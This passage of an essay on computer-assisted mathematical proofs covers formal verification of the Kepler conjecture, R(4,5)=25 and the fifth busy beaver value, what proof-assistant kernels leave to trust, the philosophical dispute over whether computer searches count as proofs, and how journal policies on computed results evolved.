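| Written argument | About 300 pages of text | About 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | 18,762 listed, from a search through about 2 billion | A few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | More than 23,000, after splitting into smaller ranges | About 5,000 processor-hours |

A second run of the inequalities at Radboud University gave the same results. The official account of the project was published in 2017, after three years of refereeing. Davenport and colleagues remark that "formal" does not mean "simple".

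Flyspeck certifies a version of the proof that Hales rewrote for formalisation, not the 1998 original. The new version replaces all the nonlinear inequalities and uses a better way of dividing space, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. This division needs more computation but makes the text much shorter. The longer list of tame graphs comes from the new version.

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the original proof of a step called the main estimate, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) corrects it. The team also found a bug in the symmetry breaking of the original graph program. The 1998 search never reached the faulty code, so its list was correct, and rerunning the program would not have revealed the bug. The same bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs.

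### R(4,5) = 25

Brendan McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski proved in 1995 that any group of 25 people includes four who all know one another or five who are all strangers. James Kalbfleisch had shown with an example in 1965 that a group of 24 may include neither. Mathematicians therefore call 25 a Ramsey number and write R(4,5) = 25.

A group of 25 people has 300 pairs, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible patterns of acquaintance. McKay and Radziszowski began by assuming that a counterexample exists and choosing one person in it. No three of that person's acquaintances can all know one another, because those three and the chosen person would form a forbidden group of four. It follows from known results on smaller Ramsey numbers that the person has at most 13 acquaintances and, by a similar argument, at most 17 strangers. Between 7 and 13 of the other 24 people must therefore be acquaintances.

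The remaining work is to show that, for every possible pattern among the acquaintances and every possible pattern among the strangers, no way of connecting the two groups works. McKay and Radziszowski guarded against bugs by doing the computations with two different implementations, but both relied on the same argument about what to compute.

In *A Formal Proof of R(4,5)=25*, Gauthier and Brown (2024) verified the whole theorem in the proof assistant HOL4. In the process, they noticed a way to shorten the argument. Adding up everyone's number of acquaintances counts each acquainted pair twice, so the total is even. If all 25 people had an odd number of acquaintances, the total would be odd. At least one person must therefore have an even number, which leaves only 8, 10 and 12 to consider. The 1995 proof had used this idea only to exclude 11.

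These three cases still give about 58 million pairs of patterns. Gauthier and Brown combined similar patterns by leaving some acquaintances undecided, which left about 828,000 problems. The SAT solver MiniSat showed that none had a solution, and HOL4 then rebuilt every refutation from its own rules of logic. The work took almost nine days on four large computers and involved about a petabyte of proof files, roughly five times the size of the Pythagorean triples proof.

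### The fifth busy beaver value

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If the table has no entry, the machine halts. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps a machine with n states can take before halting when it starts on a tape of all 0s.

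Running every machine with n states is not enough to find S(n), even though there are only finitely many of them. A run can show that a machine halts, but not that it never will, and Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine whether a machine halts for every machine. Each search therefore needs its own collection of arguments to show that certain machines run forever.

In 1965, Shen Lin and Tibor Radó published the proof that S(3) = 21. Their program settled all but 40 machines, which they resolved by hand. In 1983, Allen Brady proved that S(4) = 107. He studied long printouts of the machines his program had left over and reported that it was "determined to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. Readers of either proof had to trust these judgments or repeat the work.

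Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted the next year that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program that left only 43 machines unresolved, but it consisted of about 6,000 lines of undocumented code, so others could hardly tell whether its results were correct.

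In 2022 Tristan Stérin started an online project, bbchallenge, to determine the fifth Busy Beaver value. Most of the volunteers had no academic post. They wrote "deciders", programs that each recognise some kinds of machine that never halt. Many deciders work by finding a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains no halting situation and cannot be left once the machine is in it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project accepted a decider only if someone else had reproduced its results with a separate program and there was a written proof that the method was correct.

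In spring 2024 a contributor using the name mxdys released a complete Coq proof, which made these rules unnecessary. It builds on the volunteers' two years of work and adds many new ideas. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables. The proof fills in a table entry only when a machine reaches it and treats relabelled machines as one, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. Coq performs this enumeration itself, so nobody has to trust a separate program to list every machine.

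Thirteen machines still needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. Lin and Radó also had to treat some machines individually, but in 2024 Coq checked the individual proofs along with the rest. The same project confirmed the values for three and four states, so the earlier judgments made by hand had led to the right answers.

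### What a proof assistant leaves to trust

Most proof assistants have a small central program, the kernel, that checks every logical step. HOL Light's kernel has only a few hundred lines of code. Bugs elsewhere in the system may make a proof harder to find, but they should not allow a false theorem through. If the kernel can check an answer directly, it does not need to check the method used to find it. For example, Gauthier and Brown used an unverified program to match graphs that differ only in their labels, and HOL4 then confirmed each matching.

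Relying on the kernel alone is harder when a computation is large. Isabelle checks Flyspeck's tame graphs in a few hours by translating its formulas into an ordinary programming language and running them. Hales reports an estimate that the same work might take 3,000 hours using HOL Light's basic rules. Coq's fast evaluation, which made the busy beaver proof practical, also adds software that has to be correct. Gauthier and Brown could not load all their results into HOL4 in a reasonable time, so they skipped one of its routine dependency checks and checked the dependencies separately.

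The processor, operating system and compiler also have to work correctly. Gonthier defends relying on them on the grounds that they are general-purpose products which people test on many other jobs. Rechecking a proof in a second proof assistant gives further protection, and Mark Adams replayed the main part of Flyspeck in one called HOL Zero. Adams argues that an auditor should allow for deliberate fraud as well as honest mistakes. Coq experts examined the busy beaver proof partly to make sure it did not exploit a flaw in Coq.

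No kernel can check whether the formal statement means what people intended. For the four-colour theorem, Gonthier had to define when two regions are neighbours: they must share a border point that is not a corner, which is a point that touches at least three regions. Without this exception, all the slices of a pie would be neighbours at the centre, and a map could need any number of colours. Coq would accept either definition, so a reader must check about 40 lines of definitions and about 100 lines of assumptions about real numbers, but can skip the rest of the proof. The busy beaver statement and its definitions take 121 lines, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, requires the same kind of check.

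The formal statement of the Kepler conjecture bounds the number of balls in a region rather than their density. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a constant c such that a sphere of radius r around a fixed point contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres, for every r ≥ 1. Dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and the second term approaches zero as r grows. Hales and colleagues also proved a list of elementary facts about their definitions, such as that squaring the square root of x gives x, to help readers confirm that the symbols have their usual meanings.

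Flyspeck's theorem about tame graphs was proved in Isabelle and the rest of the proof was done in HOL Light, so the team translated the theorem's statement by hand and entered it in HOL Light as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

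## The dispute over whether a computer search is a proof

Mathematicians had been publishing the results of computer searches for more than twenty years, and hardly anyone had objected, when Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem started a dispute that soon drew in philosophers. Some critics doubted that the proof was correct, while others accepted it but complained that it explained nothing. Gonthier's formal proof left little room for doubt about correctness after 2005, but mathematicians still complain about the lack of explanation.

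### Why the argument began in 1976

Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, traces the unease to the kind of work the computer did. Numerical calculation by machine does not challenge anyone's idea of proof, because the machine only does more of what people already did. In a proof by exhaustion, however, readers must accept that a program has dealt correctly with cases they will never see. They can study the strategy and the program, but they cannot hold the whole argument in mind at once. Ochigame, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, associates the ideal of a proof that can be grasped in this way with Descartes.

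This can only be part of the explanation, because some earlier searches were exhaustive too. In 1956 a search on SWAC showed that there is only one projective plane of order 8, and the 1962 theorem on cubic residues covers infinitely many primes. Computers had also already established a result that nobody could realistically check by hand, when Robinson's program showed in 1952 that 2²²⁸¹ − 1 is prime.

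The fame of the four color problem probably mattered more. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes the opinion that more mathematicians had probably worked on it than on any other problem. Anyone can understand the statement in a minute, and people had been trying to prove it for 124 years. Many of them hoped for a proof built on a new idea, whereas nobody expects a deep reason why one particular 687-digit number is prime.

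Some mathematicians disliked the proof's lack of structure and distrusted calculations that no person could verify, according to *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017). Graph theorists replied that other proofs in their field were about as complicated.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie devoted a chapter to the episode in his book on the history of computers and proof. He records Kenneth Appel's story of a lecture that Haken's son Armin gave at Berkeley in 1977. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was. Appel's son Andrew, a computer scientist, retells the story in *Graph Coloring and Machine Proofs in Computer Science, 1977-2017*.

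The younger listeners had the better reason to worry, because the best-known errors in the proof were in the part done by hand. Earlier hand proofs of the same theorem had also been faulty. Kempe's, from 1879, and Peter Guthrie Tait's, from 1880, each stood for 11 years before anyone noticed the mistake, according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021).

The Berkeley story is only an anecdote about one audience. Most of the other evidence about mathematicians' views consists of remarks by prominent individuals, which cannot show how many of their colleagues agreed. The evidence does fit a view of mathematics as several cultures with different standards. *Some Random Thoughts Generated by Reading the Article of Donald Mackenzie* largely endorses MacKenzie's account and holds that mathematics has "not one mode of validation and acceptance but many".

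### A larger search with fewer objections

The size of the computation does not seem to have caused the dispute, since Lam's larger search for a projective plane of order 10 did not cause a bigger one. The press presented his 1988 result as a proof that no one could check, but it met little opposition from mathematicians, according to a *Scientific American* article that Spencer summarised for an online forum in *Computers in mathematical proofs* (1989). The article pointed out that someone could at least in principle check the four-colour proof by hand, but not Lam's.

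Ronald Graham told the magazine that nobody had flatly refused to accept Lam's result, as some had with Appel and Haken's. Haken's explanation was simply that many of the objectors had been older mathematicians who had since retired. This fits the Berkeley story, although both accounts come from people with a stake in the four-colour proof. Lam's problem was also much less famous, and probably fewer people had hoped to learn something from its solution.

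Although there were few objections, Science News later reported that some mathematicians remained sceptical and that many were waiting for some form of confirmation. Lam himself regarded the result as more like an experimental finding than a definitive proof. In 1991 he asked how people should receive a proof "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors", and wrote that a computer-based proof "is never absolute". This caution was reasonable, since the counts from a later search by Bright and colleagues suggest that Lam's list of starting configurations was incomplete.

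### Tymoczko's argument

Lam's description of his own result resembles what the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko wrote about the four-colour theorem in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1979. Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone and a posteriori if it depends on observation or experiment. Mathematics is the standard example of a priori knowledge. Secco and Pereira reconstruct Tymoczko's argument as follows.

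1. Proofs convince mathematicians, are surveyable, and can in principle be written out in a formal system. A proof is surveyable if a person can read through it and check it as a whole.
2. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians fill the gap by trusting the computer, and this trust rests on "a complex set of empirical factors", such as how well the machine and its programs work.
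4. Accepting the proof therefore brings experiment into mathematics, and the four-colour theorem is the first theorem that people know only a posteriori.

Tymoczko accepted the four-color theorem and wanted philosophers to revise their idea of proof so that its proof would count. He also wanted them to give up the belief that mathematics relies only on proofs and is more certain than any natural science.

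Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko's argument uses "survey" in two senses, sometimes meaning to take in a proof at a glance and sometimes to check every step. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler between local surveyability, which means being able to check each step, and global surveyability, which means being able to see that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The proof of the four-colour theorem is globally surveyable, because a reader can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, but nobody can go through all the reducibility tests by hand.

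### Proofs and the means of checking them

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. People need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but surveyability is "not part of what it is to be a proof", as quoted in the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*. Teller compared the computer to a good mathematician whose argument is too hard for him to follow. Neither his inability to follow the mathematician nor everyone's inability to follow a computer makes the argument a proof in some new sense.

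Teller's reply counters the claim that mathematicians must change the meaning of "proof". If the computer carried out valid steps, there is a proof in the old sense, whether or not anyone has read it. But Tymoczko also made a claim about knowledge, which Teller's distinction does not refute. Someone who has not surveyed the steps still needs a reason to believe they are valid, and that reason may be empirical.

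Swart (1980) questioned in *The American Mathematical Monthly* whether the four-colour proof was unusual. Every proof by exhaustion shows that a theorem follows if certain cases have some property, lists all the cases, and confirms that each has the property. The last step ranges from checks a person can do mentally to those that need a computer, with Tarry's hand proof about the 36 officers in between. Swart concluded that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them.

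The two ends of the range differ, even though there is no sharp boundary between them. A reader can confirm the six dead ends in the five-number puzzle but not well over a thousand reducibility tests. Swart seems to have felt this difference, because he also proposed a category between conjecture and theorem. He called it an "agnogram", a statement that people have verified as best they could but without the assurance they attach to theorems.

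In *Passages of Proof*, Calude, Calude and Marcus take Swart to have classed the four-colour theorem as an agnogram, and they see two problems with this category. First, a claim that computers have verified only up to a large bound, such as Goldbach's conjecture, might also qualify, although Swart wanted agnograms to rank above conjectures. Second, Swart's theorems are statements that individual mathematicians can check independently, but it is unclear how many must do so. Only a handful of people claim to understand Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, and everyone else relies on their word.

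Some proofs are too long for one person to survey even when no computer is involved. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of algebraic structures called finite groups, fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages in about 500 articles by some 100 authors. This counts against any definition of proof that requires one person to survey the whole. A defender of Tymoczko could answer that specialists have between them read every page, whereas nobody has read every step of the computer's work.

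In 1984 Kenneth Appel described what he called an "easily replicable proof", in which readers get the program, a way to check the inputs and evidence that the run finished. Anyone who still has doubts can write a separate program. The main remaining risk is that the author and the checker have both misread the same input, which Appel considered less worrying than the difficulties of doing similar work by hand.

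### Experiments and calculations

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the four-colour proof has an empirical ingredient but denied that this was new. People who calculate by hand also rely on a physical process that can go wrong, and on evidence that it did not. For example, mistakes in the hand calculations on Fermat's last theorem went unnoticed until the SWAC run.

Detlefsen and Luker refute Tymoczko's claim that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem known a posteriori. By his own criteria, the primality of 2²²⁸¹ − 1 was already known that way in 1952. But they concede most of what he said about experiment. Their position is worse than Tymoczko's for anyone who wants to keep mathematics free of experiment, because it affects old proofs as well as new ones.

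*When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) defends the separation between mathematics and empirical science with a different example. Extensive calculations suggested that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. This is a good reason not to confuse an exhaustive search with verification up to a bound. It does not answer Tymoczko, however, because he compared people's trust in the computer to a scientist's trust in an instrument, not the computer's work to a sample of cases.

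Even if that comparison is right, the result is not necessarily less certain. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem established by a large computation is known only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Robertson and colleagues had made a similar point about their 1997 proof. They admitted that people must take the compiler and hardware on faith, but thought a consistent machine error across all their runs was far less likely than human error in the same amount of case-checking. They also conceded, in a passage that Calude and colleagues quote, that checking a program is much harder than checking a written proof of the same length.

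### Burge's comparison with memory

Tyler Burge argued that trust in a computer need not be empirical. Duede and Davey (2024) defend his view in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* and explain it by comparison with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may use a lemma she remembers proving that morning. She does not first test her memory or include its reliability as a premise. On Burge's view, she is entitled to trust her memory unless she has a reason not to, and her knowledge of the theorem is still a priori.

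Burge calls memory a "rational resource", something people use in the course of reasoning. A thermometer is not one, because reading it goes beyond reasoning. He counts Appel and Haken's computer as a rational resource because it carried out their own method and they understood what it was doing at every stage. They had to test the machine before relying on it, but the theorem follows from the reasoning the machine carried out, not from the test results. If a brilliant mathematician's explanations made no sense to anyone, a good track record would give people some evidence for the results, but not the kind of entitlement that a rational resource provides.

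The program tested configurations for reducibility, rather than colouring 1,834 maps as Duede and Davey say. This mistake doesn't undermine their argument, which depends only on the program's users having understood its method.

The comparison with memory is weaker. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's description of memory as purely preservative, meaning that it keeps a belief available without adding to its justification. A mathematician who remembers a lemma has proved it before. Nobody had worked through the reducibility tests before the computer ran them, so there was no earlier justification for the machine to preserve. If one replies that the computer extends reasoning instead of storing it, the comparison with memory no longer gives much support to the claim that trusting the computer is not empirical.

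Burge's account also gives different answers for Appel and Haken's search and Lam's. Appel and Haken had no particular reason to think that their machine had malfunctioned, so they could rely on it by default. Lam expected undetected faults, and his defence of the result relied on an estimate of how often the CRAY failed. That estimate is an empirical premise, so Tymoczko's description fits Lam's original search better than it fits Appel and Haken's proof, which Tymoczko was writing about. It is less clear whether the description fits the later search by Bright and colleagues, because its certificates make it unnecessary to trust the solver.

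### Certainty and understanding

Many mathematicians who disliked the four-colour proof objected that it explained too little, not that the hardware might be unreliable. Paul Halmos said that a good proof sheds light on why a theorem is true, and he found it hard to say what anyone had learned from this one. He complained that the proof relied in effect on an oracle, and that oracles "are not mathematics!" He hoped that in a hundred years the theorem would be an exercise for first-year graduate students, provable in a couple of pages. Reuben Hersh, who writes about the philosophy of mathematics, was gloomier and concluded that "it wasn't a good problem after all". Paul Erdős wrote in 1991 that he would be much happier with a proof that did not use a computer, but that "beggars cannot be choosers".

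The geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", beyond the knowledge that the theorem is true, and had little to do with doubt. He compared this to the experience of people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they did not really want the list. Calude and colleagues count Thurston among those for whom the theorem is not yet proved. His essay does not support this, since it refers to Appel and Haken as having "completed a proof".

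Thurston's diagnosis fits Halmos and Erdős but not everyone. The older listeners at Berkeley doubted that the proof was correct, and Graham asked whether something that no human can hope to check is really a proof.

Thurston's account of how mathematicians catch errors also connects understanding with certainty. He wrote that people are not very good at checking formal correctness but are good at noticing weaknesses in ideas, and that large programs always seem to have bugs. If so, a proof that nobody understands is harder to trust because readers lose their best way of finding mistakes. His example was Wiles's proof, which experts quickly believed because of its main ideas. They were right about the approach, but the 1993 version had a gap that took Wiles and Richard Taylor another year to repair.

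Proof assistants have since weakened this connection. Thurston considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being. The computer scientist John McCarthy was more optimistic. In a draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), he wrote that the way to make the four-colour proof more elegant, intelligible and convincing was to use the computer more, not less. He wanted a single run of a program, together with a machine-checked proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes. Gonthier did something very close to this in 2005.

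Gonthier's work made the proof more convincing, as McCarthy had predicted, but it gave readers no simple reason why four colours are enough. It should have satisfied the critics if they had only wanted certainty, but Cook wrote in September 2026 that everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true and that there has never been a satisfying proof. Doubt about whether the proof was correct was therefore a separate objection from disappointment at how little it explained, even if the same people sometimes raised both.

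An opaque proof can leave mathematicians unsatisfied and also without ideas they could use in other work. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a machine produced a valid but incomprehensible proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the ideas about modularity that made Wiles's proof important to the rest of number theory.

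Critics who want an explanation of the four-colour theorem assume that one exists. The graph theorists Tommy Jensen and Bjarne Toft asked whether there is a short proof that a competent mathematician could check by hand in, say, two weeks, and nobody has produced one. Haken and Graham both said the principle that simple theorems should have simple proofs is a religious belief, not a law of nature, and is demonstrably false in some artificial mathematical systems. The mathematician Ian Stewart thought it was probably naive to expect every provable theorem to have an intellectually satisfying proof.

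## How computer search changed publication and research habits

Mathematical journals had to decide what to do with computed results decades before the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. In the 1930s a number theorist with a long table had almost nowhere to publish it, as Derrick Lehmer found when the *Annals of Mathematics* rejected his Bernoulli numbers. In 1943 Lehmer and Raymond Archibald began editing a new quarterly for such material, the National Research Council's *Mathematical Tables and other Aids to Computation*. Its first twelve issues contain 158 numbered reviews of tables, as well as corrections to published ones. A regular section listed unpublished tables so that people who needed one could learn that it existed.

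The quarterly took the name *Mathematics of Computation* in 1960. It published Lehman's counterexample to Pólya's conjecture that year and the theorem on cubic residues in 1962. General journals accepted computer results too, if the question was well known. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* printed the SWAC work on Fermat's last theorem in 1954, the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed the two-sentence refutation of Euler's conjecture in 1966, and the *Canadian Journal of Mathematics* printed Lam's result in 1989.

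### A journal for experiments

Computations that suggested a theorem without proving it were harder to publish. The journal *Experimental Mathematics* was founded in 1992 to change this. According to its *Statement of Philosophy & Publishing Criteria*, the best-known journals had sometimes been unwilling to publish experimental results, "regardless of merit". The new journal accepted conjectures and the data behind them, but expected authors to include a proof if they had one. Other researchers had to be able to repeat the experiments, and referees could ask for the programs. The editors refused long printouts because they wanted results that a person could understand.

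David Epstein, a founder of the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, told Horgan for *The Death of Proof* (1993) that Gauss did experimental calculations before constructing proofs. "What's new is that it's respectable," Epstein said, though a colleague had suggested calling the journal the *Journal of Unproved Theorems*.

Brute-force search was only a small part of this. dblp's *Experimental Mathematics, Volume 1* lists seven research papers in the first issue, and only one has a title that refers to the kind of result exhaustive searches produce, the nonexistence of certain projective planes of order 15. Steven Krantz, whom Horgan describes as one of the most vocal defenders of tradition against the computer, co-wrote another of the seven.

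Experiments of this kind had already led to one of the best-known conjectures in number theory. In the early 1960s, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a computer to study particular elliptic curves and noticed a pattern that became the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Ochigame considers such experiments the least controversial way to use a computer to go through cases, since nobody has to accept the output as a proof.

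### Rules for referees and for code

A search that forms part of a proof gives referees more work. Thomas (2004), in *Welcome to the maths lab*, reports that the *Annals* decided in about 1994 to accept such proofs and had teams of referees check the computer sections thoroughly. The editor Robert MacPherson gave the main reason, that "there are interesting theorems that can only be proved using computers". The approach worked until Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, with 250 pages of text and more than 3 gigabytes of code and data. The editors had hoped a complete check would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs, but MacPherson said they had "failed".

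By November 2004 the *Annals of Mathematics* no longer expected referees to verify the computer part of a proof to the same standard as the text. Under the current policy, given on its *Editorial Board* page, the journal considers computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important mathematical theorems". Referees check the human part in the usual way, but the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". Instead, they examine the authors' precautions against errors, such as interval arithmetic to control rounding errors, readable code and consistency checks to reduce programming mistakes, and repeated calculations to detect machine faults. The journal prints the human part and keeps the code, documentation and output on its website.

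Under this policy, the *Annals* can publish a theorem even if no referee has checked the whole proof. Thomas compares the computer part of a proof to an experiment in chemistry or biology, where the ultimate test is whether others can replicate the result. The editors hoped that people would prove such theorems again by other methods, even if the new proofs also needed a computer.

Replication is much easier if the original program survives, and the code for Lam's search did not. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) recommend giving access to software and choosing a repository that will last, but leave the standards to each research community. The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) goes further and requires authors to deposit their code or publish it with the article. It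 also borrows the *Annals*' demand for "transparent surveyable code", meaning code that an interested person can readily check. These rules apply to any calculation a proof relies on, not only to searches, and none of them asks for a certificate or a formal proof. (The *Annals* now also requires a declaration of AI use, under Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines*.)

### "The Death of Proof"

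Horgan's article, the cover story of *Scientific American* in October 1993, suggested that mathematicians might have to accept their results as only provisionally true. The mathematician Keith Devlin told him that proof would become less important within fifty years. Horgan's evidence included computer graphics, pressure from funding agencies, very long handwritten proofs and "transparent proofs", which a reader can verify with near certainty by checking a few points. Only two of his main examples, the four-colour theorem and R(4,5) = 25, were proved by exhaustive search.

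Many mathematicians were furious. Thurston, one of Horgan's main sources, wrote to the magazine that "The Life of Proof" would have been a better title, according to Scientific American's *How William Thurston (RIP) Helped Bring About "The Death of Proof"*. Lance Fortnow, who helped invent transparent proofs, recalls in Computational Complexity's *QED* (2019) that someone accused him, probably sarcastically, of killing mathematics. He points out that he and his colleagues had proved their theorems in the traditional way.

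David Hoffman, another source, took a different kind of revenge by naming a surface after Horgan. The "Horgan surface", which he found with Hermann Karcher, at first looked like a new minimal surface, a mathematical relative of a soap film, but turned out to have gaps. In *The "Horgan Surface" and "The Death of Proof"*, Horgan (2024) notes with some pleasure that they had not proved that the surface does not exist. Matthias Weber proved in 1998 that its most symmetric form does not.

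### Zeilberger's priced theorems

The combinatorialist Doron Zeilberger (1993) made a more precise forecast the same year in *Theorems for a Price*. He started from a method that he and Herbert Wilf had developed for proving identities, which are equations that hold for all values of their variables.

To prove that the entries in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to 2ⁿ, we can divide each entry by 2ⁿ and show that every row then adds up to 1. The method is to find a formula G such that, from row n to row n + 1, the kth entry changes by exactly G(k + 1) − G(k). Here G(k) is minus the (k − 1)th undivided entry of row n, divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. When we add up the changes across the row, the G terms cancel, so the total is the same for every row. Row 0 is a single 1, so the total is always 1. G is a certificate, since anyone can confirm it with a little algebra.

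A computer finds G by solving a system of linear equations. For a complicated identity, the coefficients contain symbols, and solving the system can take far too long. Zeilberger suggested replacing the symbols with numbers. The system has more equations than unknowns, so it is very unlikely to have a solution by chance. If it can be solved for several choices of numbers, the identity is almost certainly true. He thought paying for complete certainty was a waste of money unless the identity was known to imply the Riemann hypothesis.

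He imagined an abstract from around 2100 stating that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999 and that settling it with certainty would cost $10 billion. Anyone who deduced a theorem from two such results would add their prices. He expected that mathematicians would eventually stop tracking the prices and give up rigour altogether.

Goldbach's conjecture is a poor example, because a price makes sense only if someone has reduced the claim to a finite calculation. Zeilberger's method does this for a large class of identities, but nobody has done it for Goldbach's conjecture. George Andrews, an expert on such identities, replied to Zeilberger in 1994 with the article "The death of proof? Semi-rigorous mathematics? You've got to be kidding!" The dispute was friendly, and Zeilberger thanked Andrews in *Curing the Andrews syndrom* for stimulating discussions.

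### How the forecasts fared

One of Zeilberger's papers, *A Proof of George Andrews' and Dave Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* (2008), reduced the proof of a formula for counting certain symmetrical stacks of cubes to a finite calculation that was too large to carry out at the time. The paper presented this as at least as good as a rigorous proof and suggested that the calculation would probably be easy in twenty years. Within a few years, Zeilberger, Christoph Koutschan and Manuel Kauers found a way to finish it, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the rigorous proof in 2011.

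In *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be* (2017), Zeilberger complains that the same journal rejected his and Drew Sills's non-rigorous refutation of a conjecture by Hans Rademacher. *Mathematics of Computation* then rejected the refutation as "too computational".

Better methods made a full proof cheaper for the stacks of cubes, although Zeilberger had expected absolute certainty to become more and more expensive. Proof assistants have since lowered the cost of certainty for some very large searches, such as those for the Kepler conjecture and the fifth busy beaver value.

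For *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All* (2019), Horgan asked several experts about his thesis. Scott Aaronson told him that the last quarter century had "not been kind" to it. Aaronson thought that rigour survived because mathematicians build on each other's work. Someone who uses a non-rigorous method may know when to trust it, but other people usually don't, and they need rigorous results to build on if they want their own to be rigorous. Horgan has no regrets and wrote in 2024 that the trends he had described were accelerating. He has a point about mathematicians' dependence on computers, but that dependence has not led them to lower their standard of proof.

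In *The Method(!) of "Guess and Check"* (2015), Zeilberger predicted that mathematicians would abandon full rigour within fifty years. He has since conceded that his opponents will win "tomorrow", but he still hopes to win "the day after tomorrow". In *Opinion 196* (June 2026), he hoped that AI would drop the "outdated" Euclidean way of doing mathematics. Five months later, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, which is about as far from semi-rigorous mathematics as a proof can be.

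Ronald Graham's 1993 remark to Horgan has held up better. He said it would be very discouraging to ask a computer about the Riemann hypothesis and hear that it was true but that "you won't be able to understand the proof". McBurnett writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that no human has read through the Lean proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

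### What happened after a search settled a question

Mathematicians sometimes proved a result by computer and later found a proof that didn't need one. The clearest examples come from the finite simple groups, 26 of which are called sporadic because they belong to none of the infinite families. Mathematicians often worked out the size and much of the structure of a sporadic group before they knew it existed. To prove that it did, they had to construct it, and for several groups this took a computer.

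| Group | First construction, by computer | Later construction without one |
|---|---|---|
| Janko's third group | Graham Higman and John McKay, 1969 | Barbara Baumeister, 1997, among others |
| Baby Monster | Jeffrey Leon and Charles Sims, 1977 | From the Monster, which Robert Griess built by hand around 1980 |
| Janko's fourth group | Simon Norton and colleagues, 1980 | Alexander Ivanov and Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, 1999 |

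These computations were not exhaustive searches. Leon and Sims, for instance, built the Baby Monster as a group of rearrangements of 13,571,955,000 objects. The computer may have been easier to replace here because people can use an existing group's subgroups and symmetries to build it another way. Lam's search showed that there is no plane of order 10, so there was no such object to study. Later researchers repeated the search with better programs, but nobody has published a proof by hand.

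John Conway studied the sequence that begins 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221, in which each term describes the one before (21 is "one two, one one", which gives 1211). He proved that the ratio between the lengths of successive terms approaches about 1.3036, and that this holds for every starting number except 22, which describes itself and so never grows. His proof and another by Mike Guy were both lost. Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* describes how Zeilberger replaced them in 1997 with a computer proof, which relies on most terms splitting into parts that develop independently.

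New theory did not always come from the search itself. Tao's proof of his theorem on discrepancy, for instance, did not draw on Konev and Lisitsa's computation. The proof of the four-colour theorem had a more direct influence, since later teams used its method of reducible configurations to develop faster ways of colouring graphs.

In other cases people moved on to a variant of the problem. In 2010 a search that took the equivalent of 35 years on a desktop computer proved that every position of Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves. Four years later another computation showed that the maximum is 26 if a half turn counts as two moves. In *Calculating the Limits of Poetic License*, Corry notes that many histories written after Wiles's proof entirely leave out the computations on Fermat's last theorem, an omission he considers a mistake.

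### Where search became routine

Cheaper computing changed daily life even for mathematicians who never ran a search. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit told Horgan in 2019 that the internet had made papers, lectures and discussions easier to find, but computers still rarely helped to create or check proofs. Wiles had not even used a computer to type his proof of Fermat's last theorem, and he doubted he would take the trouble to learn to do computer investigations.

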